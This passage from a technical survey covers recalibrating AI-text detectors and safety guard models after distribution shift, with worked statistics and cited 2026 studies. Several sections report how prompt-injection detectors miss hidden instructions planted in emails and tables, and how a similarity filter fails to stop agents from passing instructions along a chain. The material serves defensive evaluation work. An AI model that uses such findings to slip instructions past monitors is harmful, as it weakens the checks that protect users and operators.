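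F = wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂

Because F₂ can't be negative, F₁ can be as high as F/w. This limit is higher for smaller groups because their false accusations affect the average less. If the overall rate is 1%, the false accusation rate could be as high as 10% for a group that makes up a tenth of the writers, and 50% for a group that makes up one in 50.

A modest difference in scores is enough to produce the university's numbers. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, second-language writers need to average about 1.5 standard deviations higher than native speakers. If machine-written essays have the same spread and average 4.5 standard deviations higher than native speakers' essays, the university could raise the threshold until it flags only 1% of second-language writers.

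| Threshold | Native speakers flagged | Second-language writers flagged | Overall false-positive rate | Machine essays caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 1.0% | 95% |
| Stricter | About 1 of 9,000 (0.007%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 0.1% | 75% |

The stricter threshold greatly reduces false positives for the second group but misses a quarter of the machine-written essays. The two groups' false-positive rates remain unequal, and the ratio between them grows. Smirnov proves more generally that if a detector's scores for human text depend only on how typical the writing is, and one group's writing is more typical, then no shared threshold can equalise the false-positive rates unless the detector stops distinguishing machine text from human text altogether. Separate thresholds avoid that limit but require the university to know which group each writer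 belongs to.

In Smirnov's measurements, the ELECTRA detector flagged 40% of formal student essays at a threshold that flagged only 1% of mostly informal human answers. A vendor that tested it only on informal writing could truthfully advertise a 1% false-positive rate, even though the detector would be unusable for a university.

### Languages other than English

False-positive rates are much harder to find for languages other than English. Kirichenko reviewed 73 studies and found none that estimated them for both formal and translated Russian prose. The search mostly used English keywords, so it may have missed studies in Russian journals. Smirnov reports that detectors also flag formal human writing in Chinese too often.

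Published accuracy figures don't show what share of human authors would have their work flagged as AI-generated. In one Russian benchmark that Kirichenko describes, detectors recognised freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine-translated text with only 62.1%. In a study of scientific documents, F1 was 0.968 in Russian and 0.825 in English, so English isn't always the easier language for detection.

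Kirichenko's collection of 1,882 Russian documents shows why high scores in a new language need checking. A classifier given only each document's source separated human from machine texts almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. Removing emphasis markers from a text without changing its wording also switched a confident verdict of machine authorship to human for every model to which the test applied.

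## What recalibration can and cannot recover

Adjusting a detector's threshold or probabilities takes much less work than retraining it, so it is a natural first step when error rates change on new text. The results have been mixed. Tehabsim and colleagues brought the false-positive rate on real users' prompts back to its target, but the detector then missed many more attacks. Shire and Kim found no acceptable threshold for harmless prompts about security. Whether an adjustment works depends on how the scores of harmless and bad texts have moved relative to each other.

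### Four corrections

The simplest correction is a new threshold, set by the usual quantile rule on n harmless texts from the new product or country:

τ′ = (1 − α) quantile of s(x₁), …, s(xₙ)

where α is again the false-positive budget. The scores themselves stay as they are.

Temperature scaling changes the probabilities instead. If z is the detector's raw output in log-odds, the corrected probability is

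p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

Dividing the log-odds z by a temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which helps if the detector is overconfident. Developers choose the T that makes the labels of a validation set most probable, so they need both harmless and bad examples. Platt scaling replaces z/T with az + b, which can also shift all the log-odds up or down. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from the detector's scores to probabilities.

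Another correction applies to prior probability shift, in which only the share of bad inputs changes, here from π to π′. By Bayes' rule,

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(P(x | bad) / P(x | harmless)) + log(π / (1 − π))

Only the last term depends on the share of bad inputs, so the developer can correct for a change in that share by adding log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π)) to the log-odds of every text. Suppose half the training texts were attacks (π = 0.5), but only one input in 1,000 is an attack once the detector is in use (π′ = 0.001). A text that had a 99% probability of being an attack then drops to about 9%. Most guard models don't compute the likelihood ratio separately. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents one that does, by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. The model converts this ratio into a probability by assuming that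 both labels are equally common, and a company could replace that assumption with its own estimate of how common unsafe texts are.

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used it to screen emails for phishing. It compares a new text's score with those of n harmless calibration texts:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

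The program flags the text if p(x) ≤ α. It then flags a harmless text with probability at most α, provided that the text and the calibration texts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The bound holds because exchangeability makes the new text's score equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores.

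Harmless texts from a new market don't meet the condition. If the probability of any set of texts differs by at most ε between the old and new harmless populations, the bound rises from α to α + ε. An ε of 0.05 weakens a 1% guarantee to 6%. Bista and colleagues note that monitoring can reveal such a shift but doesn't restore the guarantee.

On familiar mail, conformal calibration limited false positives better than the alternatives did with Claude Sonnet 4, which gave only 11 different scores. An ordinary threshold, set on 1,705 harmless emails with a target false-positive rate of 1%, produced a rate of 4.0%, and temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't change it. Conformal calibration had the same target and lowered the rate to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With that many emails, chance is very unlikely to explain a rate of 4% instead of 1%. The difference between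 the methods probably comes from how they treated tied scores.

### What stays the same when the order does

Suppose recalibration replaces each detector score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing. The texts stay in the same order, so every bad text that outscored a harmless one still does. AUROC is the share of pairs of one bad and one harmless text in which the bad text scores higher, so it can't change. Flagging texts with s > τ is the same as flagging texts with g(s) > g(τ). If a detector caught 40% of bad texts at a 1% false-positive rate before recalibration, it still catches 40% at that rate afterwards.

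Temperature scaling, the log-odds correction and Platt scaling with a positive a are all strictly increasing functions of the detector's score, so they don't change how it ranks texts. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties, which removes some possible thresholds but doesn't improve the ranking. Conformal calibration picks one of the existing thresholds. All of these methods can move a detector to a better operating point, but only to one that could already be reached by changing the threshold on the original scores.

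An example shows when recalibration is enough. Suppose a detector's scores for harmless texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for bad texts follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.326 gives a 1% false-positive rate and 75% detection. The scores then shift by 1 in different ways, and after each shift the developer resets the threshold to flag 1% of the new harmless texts.

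| What changes | False positives, old threshold | Detection, old threshold | New threshold | Detection, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 75% | 2.326 | 75% |
| Both groups rise | 9.2% | 95% | 3.326 | 75% |
| Both groups fall | 0.04% | 37% | 1.326 | 75% |
| Only harmless scores rise | 9.2% | 75% | 3.326 | 37% |
| Only bad scores fall | 1.0% | 37% | 2.326 | 37% |

If harmless and attack scores shift by the same amount, a new threshold restores both the false positive rate and the detection rate, and AUROC stays at 0.983. If only the harmless scores rise, the two groups overlap more and AUROC falls to 0.921. A new threshold then brings false positives back to 1% but halves the detection rate. If only the attack scores fall, the developer sees no change in harmless traffic and keeps the old threshold, although the detector now misses most attacks.

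### Separate thresholds for each language

Using a separate threshold for each language can improve the pooled result, even though applying one increasing transformation to all the scores can't. Subtracting a different constant in each language changes how texts in different languages rank relative to each other, so the correction depends on the language as well as the score.

Suppose a shop receives equal numbers of English and Polish queries. The English scores match the first row of the table, and the Polish scores are all lower by 1. Translation similarly lowered the scores of harmless queries in Alanova and colleagues' filter. With a single threshold of 2.076, the overall false-positive rate is 1%, but almost all the false alarms are in English. Separate thresholds of 2.326 for English and 1.326 for Polish spread the false alarms evenly and catch more attacks overall.

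| Thresholds | Harmless English flagged | Harmless Polish flagged | English attacks caught | Polish attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both languages | 1.9% | 0.1% | 82% | 47% |
| Separate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
| Separate, 5% of queries misidentified | 1.4% | 1.0% | 76% | 73% |

Subtracting the offset also raises the pooled AUROC from 0.971 to 0.983, while AUROC within each language stays the same.

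The last row shows what happens if the program misidentifies the language of 5% of queries. The averages barely change, but the detector is less accurate on the misidentified queries. It flags 9.2% of harmless English queries that the program takes for Polish, and catches only 37% of Polish attacks that the program takes for English. The program could misidentify more than 5% of short or mixed-language queries.

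Correcting scores by group can also turn into training a new classifier. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built a detector from safe texts only. The detector sorts these texts into clusters by a language model's activations and scores a new text by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. When the test included harmless data from two unfamiliar datasets, AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models. Rescaling the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986.

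Unsafe texts and new harmless texts were mostly in different clusters, so the rescaling could largely learn which clusters were dangerous. The remaining test data also came from the same sources as the labelled examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the rescaling would work on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### How much data a new threshold needs

Suppose a developer sets a threshold to flag 1% of 200 harmless examples drawn at random from the new population. The threshold's true false-positive rate has a 95% range of about 0.3% to 3.6%, which is wide because only two examples score above the threshold. With 1,000 examples, the range narrows to about 0.5% to 1.8%. In the worked example, the corresponding detection rates would be 60% to 88% with 200 examples and 68% to 82% with 1,000.

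Conformal calibration doesn't remove this uncertainty, because its guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. For one sample of 200, the true rate has a 95% range of about 0.1% to 2.8%. The rule also needs a minimum sample size, because the smallest possible p(x) is 1/(n + 1). With fewer than 99 harmless texts, it can't flag anything at a 1% target, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999.

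The developer can't measure the detection rate from harmless text alone, however much of it they collect. In the worked example, the harmless scores are the same whether both groups' scores rise or only the harmless group's do. The developer would set the threshold at 3.326 either way, but the detector would catch 75% of attacks in the first case and 37% in the second. Telling these cases apart requires labelled attacks from the new population, but a hundred would be enough. If the detector catches 75 of 100, the true rate is probably between 66% and 82%.

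*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives an example from detectors that judge images together with text. After a shift, detectors built on a Qwen model flagged 35.2% of harmless inputs on average, though the intended rate was 5%. Resetting the thresholds on harmless target data lowered this to 5.0%, but that figure proves little because the test reused the harmless examples that had set the thresholds. The detectors then caught only 12.9% of bad inputs. An oracle threshold would have caught just 13.2%, so better thresholds could hardly have improved detection.

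### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Biswas measured the drop after a shift and the effect of a new threshold. The frozen thresholds came from a collection of direct prompts, and the new texts included emails and tables with hidden instructions. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation, while others changed how the model answered, for example by making it translate its output.

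The detectors gave missed attacks an average probability of being harmless between 0.99 and 1.00. These averages are high partly because a detector misses an attack only when it scores the probability of an attack below its threshold. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so the average could not have been lower than 0.972. But the missed attacks scored well below those thresholds, with averages of about 0.001 to 0.007. A company that sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore not have caught them.

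The usual measure of whether probabilities are accurate is the expected calibration error. It groups texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average predicted probability p̄ with its actual share of attacks a:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p̄_b − a_b|

For the 86M version of Prompt Guard 2 on documents with scams and misinformation, this error was only 0.062 overall, but it was 0.907 when Biswas calculated it on the attacks alone. Across all six combinations of detector and hidden instruction, it averaged 0.146 overall and 0.915 on the attacks.

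The pooled error was low because attacks were rare. Only 60 of the 838 documents were attacks, so a program that gave every document a score of 0 would have had a pooled error of 0.072. More generally, m missed attacks with scores near 0 among N documents can add at most m/N to the pooled error, and this limit shrinks as harmless texts are added.

Biswas recommends reporting the attack-only error as well, but it isn't really a test of calibration. It covers only attacks, so it equals 1 minus their average score. A detector that gave all 838 documents a probability of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated on the pooled data and have an attack-only error of 0.93. The figure of 0.907 shows that the attacks had low scores on average, but not whether a lower threshold would separate them from harmless documents.

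The test with new thresholds answers that question. Biswas reset each one to flag 1% of the harmless documents from the new collection.

| Detector | Hidden instruction | AUROC | False positives, frozen | Detection, frozen | Detection, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Scams, misinformation | 0.894 | 14.5% | 78.3% | 31.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Changed answers | 0.625 | 14.5% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
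| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Changed answers | 0.585 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Scams, misinformation | 0.444 | 39.7% | 35.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Changed answers | 0.424 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |

Resetting the thresholds lowered detection in every row. ProtectAI's detector had flagged harmless documents more often than documents with attacks, so no threshold could have made it useful.

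A language model that Biswas prompted to act as a judge seems to have had a different problem. Its AUROC on the instructions that changed answers was 0.909, but at the frozen threshold it flagged 0.1% of harmless documents and caught 19.5% of the attacks. Biswas calls this purely a calibration failure. A lower threshold would catch more attacks while keeping false positives below 1%, but probably not most of them. If scores for attacks and harmless documents were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.909 would correspond to about 33% detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

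### A similarity filter on new email templates

A threshold can also fail to transfer between two sets of ordinary business emails. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a filter meant to stop AI agents from passing hidden instructions to one another. The filter flags an agent's reply if it is too similar to the emails the agent retrieved. A reply counted as bad only if the next two agents in the chain carried out the instruction, which happened in 19 of 72 chains with the model GPT-6 Luna.

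The harmless replies included plain acknowledgements and paraphrases, but also quotations and reused templates that the user had asked for. Xiao set a new threshold on 192 of these replies, aiming for a false-positive rate below 2%, and tested it on 192 others with different request templates and source formats.

| Threshold | Bad replies caught | Harmless calibration replies flagged | Harmless test replies flagged |
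|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 11 of 19 | Not reported | 70 of 192 |
| Recalibrated | 1 of 19 | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 |

The 7.8% false-positive rate on the new templates is too high to be chance, since none of the 192 calibration replies were flagged, which suggests a true rate of at most about 1.9%. On replies by a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the recalibrated threshold flagged none of the calibration replies and 69 of the 192 test replies. In an earlier test where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the recalibrated threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 bad replies.

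Recalibration did so little because the scores poorly separated the 19 bad replies from the harmless test replies. The AUROC was 0.64, because a requested quotation resembles its source more closely than a reworded instruction does. At the default threshold, the filter flagged every complete quotation or reused template. Recalibration can't add information about what the user asked for, which the similarity score lacks, or make one score serve two conflicting policies.

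Xiao also found that the filter's published error rates were wrong. The developers' program had estimated them by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting the texts above the threshold. For one version of the filter, the published false-positive rate was 50.0%, while counting gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%. Counting the decisions a new threshold produces would avoid this error when recalibrating.

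### Probabilities when nobody can label the new text

Some companies have promised not to read their customers' inputs, so they can't label examples from the new population. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate from other data how often a guard model's verdicts are right. They trained models on 12 of 13 datasets to predict the probability that a verdict is correct, then tested them on the remaining dataset.

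The best average calibration error on the left-out datasets was 0.206, so the predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average. Treating all the same guard's verdicts as certainly correct gave an error of 0.307. The ranking transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.781. The guard was right about 37 percentage points more often on the fifth of verdicts with the highest predicted probability than on the fifth with the lowest. A company could therefore use the predictions to choose which verdicts to send to a second automatic check, but not to estimate its guard's accuracy.

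These errors are for the raw probabilities. Faulkner and colleagues also fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the training datasets, but a correction fitted there can't adjust for a change that appears only in the new data. Part of the error may come from a change in how often the guard is right. If that were the only change, the log-odds correction would fix it, but the correction requires the new accuracy, which the company is trying to estimate.

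### What a few labelled examples can do

A company that can label new text may need few examples to improve a detector's average performance. Aziz, Hanif and Koto measured this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) for six languages with little training data, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. They averaged a language model's activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts in ten better-represented languages, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction for scoring new prompts.

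The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the six languages, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85, but harmful prompts scored lower than in the other ten. Aziz and colleagues therefore gave each language its own threshold, chosen to maximise F1 on a few labelled examples. One or two examples of each class often improved F1 on new prompts. With so few examples, correcting the threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction. A larger guard model adapted to each language with the same examples did no better in most cases.

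Part of the gain carries over to other datasets and languages. Calibrating a more flexible version of the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B with a single example raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) on MultiJail from 65.3% to 76.5%. But calibrating the Llama classifier in one of the six languages and testing it in another gave an average F1 of only 0.628, compared with about 0.70 for flagging every prompt.

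A good average F1 isn't enough for a product that has to keep its false-positive rate near 1%. In the worked example, suppose the developer sets the threshold halfway between the scores of one harmless text and one bad text. The middle 95% of such thresholds would have false-positive rates from 0.2% to 45%. A few labelled examples can correct a large shift, but setting a threshold that meets a strict false-positive limit still takes hundreds of harmless examples.

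Correcting probabilities takes less data than setting a strict threshold. The practitioner guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) cites a result by Li and Yang that 50 labelled examples from the new population recovered most of the lost calibration. Temperature scaling uses all 50 examples to estimate a single number, while a 1% threshold depends only on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. The result applies only to calibration, however, and temperature scaling can't improve the detector's ranking of texts.

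### When only a different score helps

If the scores of harmless and bad texts overlap too much, the detector has to score them differently, which usually requires new training data or a new way of representing the text. Training Jiang and colleagues' encoder on translations raised its detection rate far more than a new threshold raised detection in any of the studies above.

Retraining can also correct how individual texts are scored relative to each other. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard model that gave one refusal a 98% probability of being safe and another 41%. An increasing transformation would keep the two refusals in the same order, and any threshold between their scores would still treat them differently. Pinneri and Louizos instead trained guard models, without human labels, to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer.

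After training, the larger Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on paraphrases about half as often, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Across the models, training reduced calibration error by up to 40%, about as much as temperature scaling can. The gains didn't fully extend to unfamiliar styles such as legal language or pirate talk. Among answers that Llama Guard 3 had confidently rated safe, the share with at least one changed verdict rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

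Changing what the model learns to predict may also help. Lek and colleagues built a guard model that compares two labels by repeatedly reconstructing parts of the text under each one. On seven benchmarks it hadn't trained on, its average calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, and it had the best average F1 of the guards they tested. This method takes more computation than giving one verdict. The guards had different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training method.
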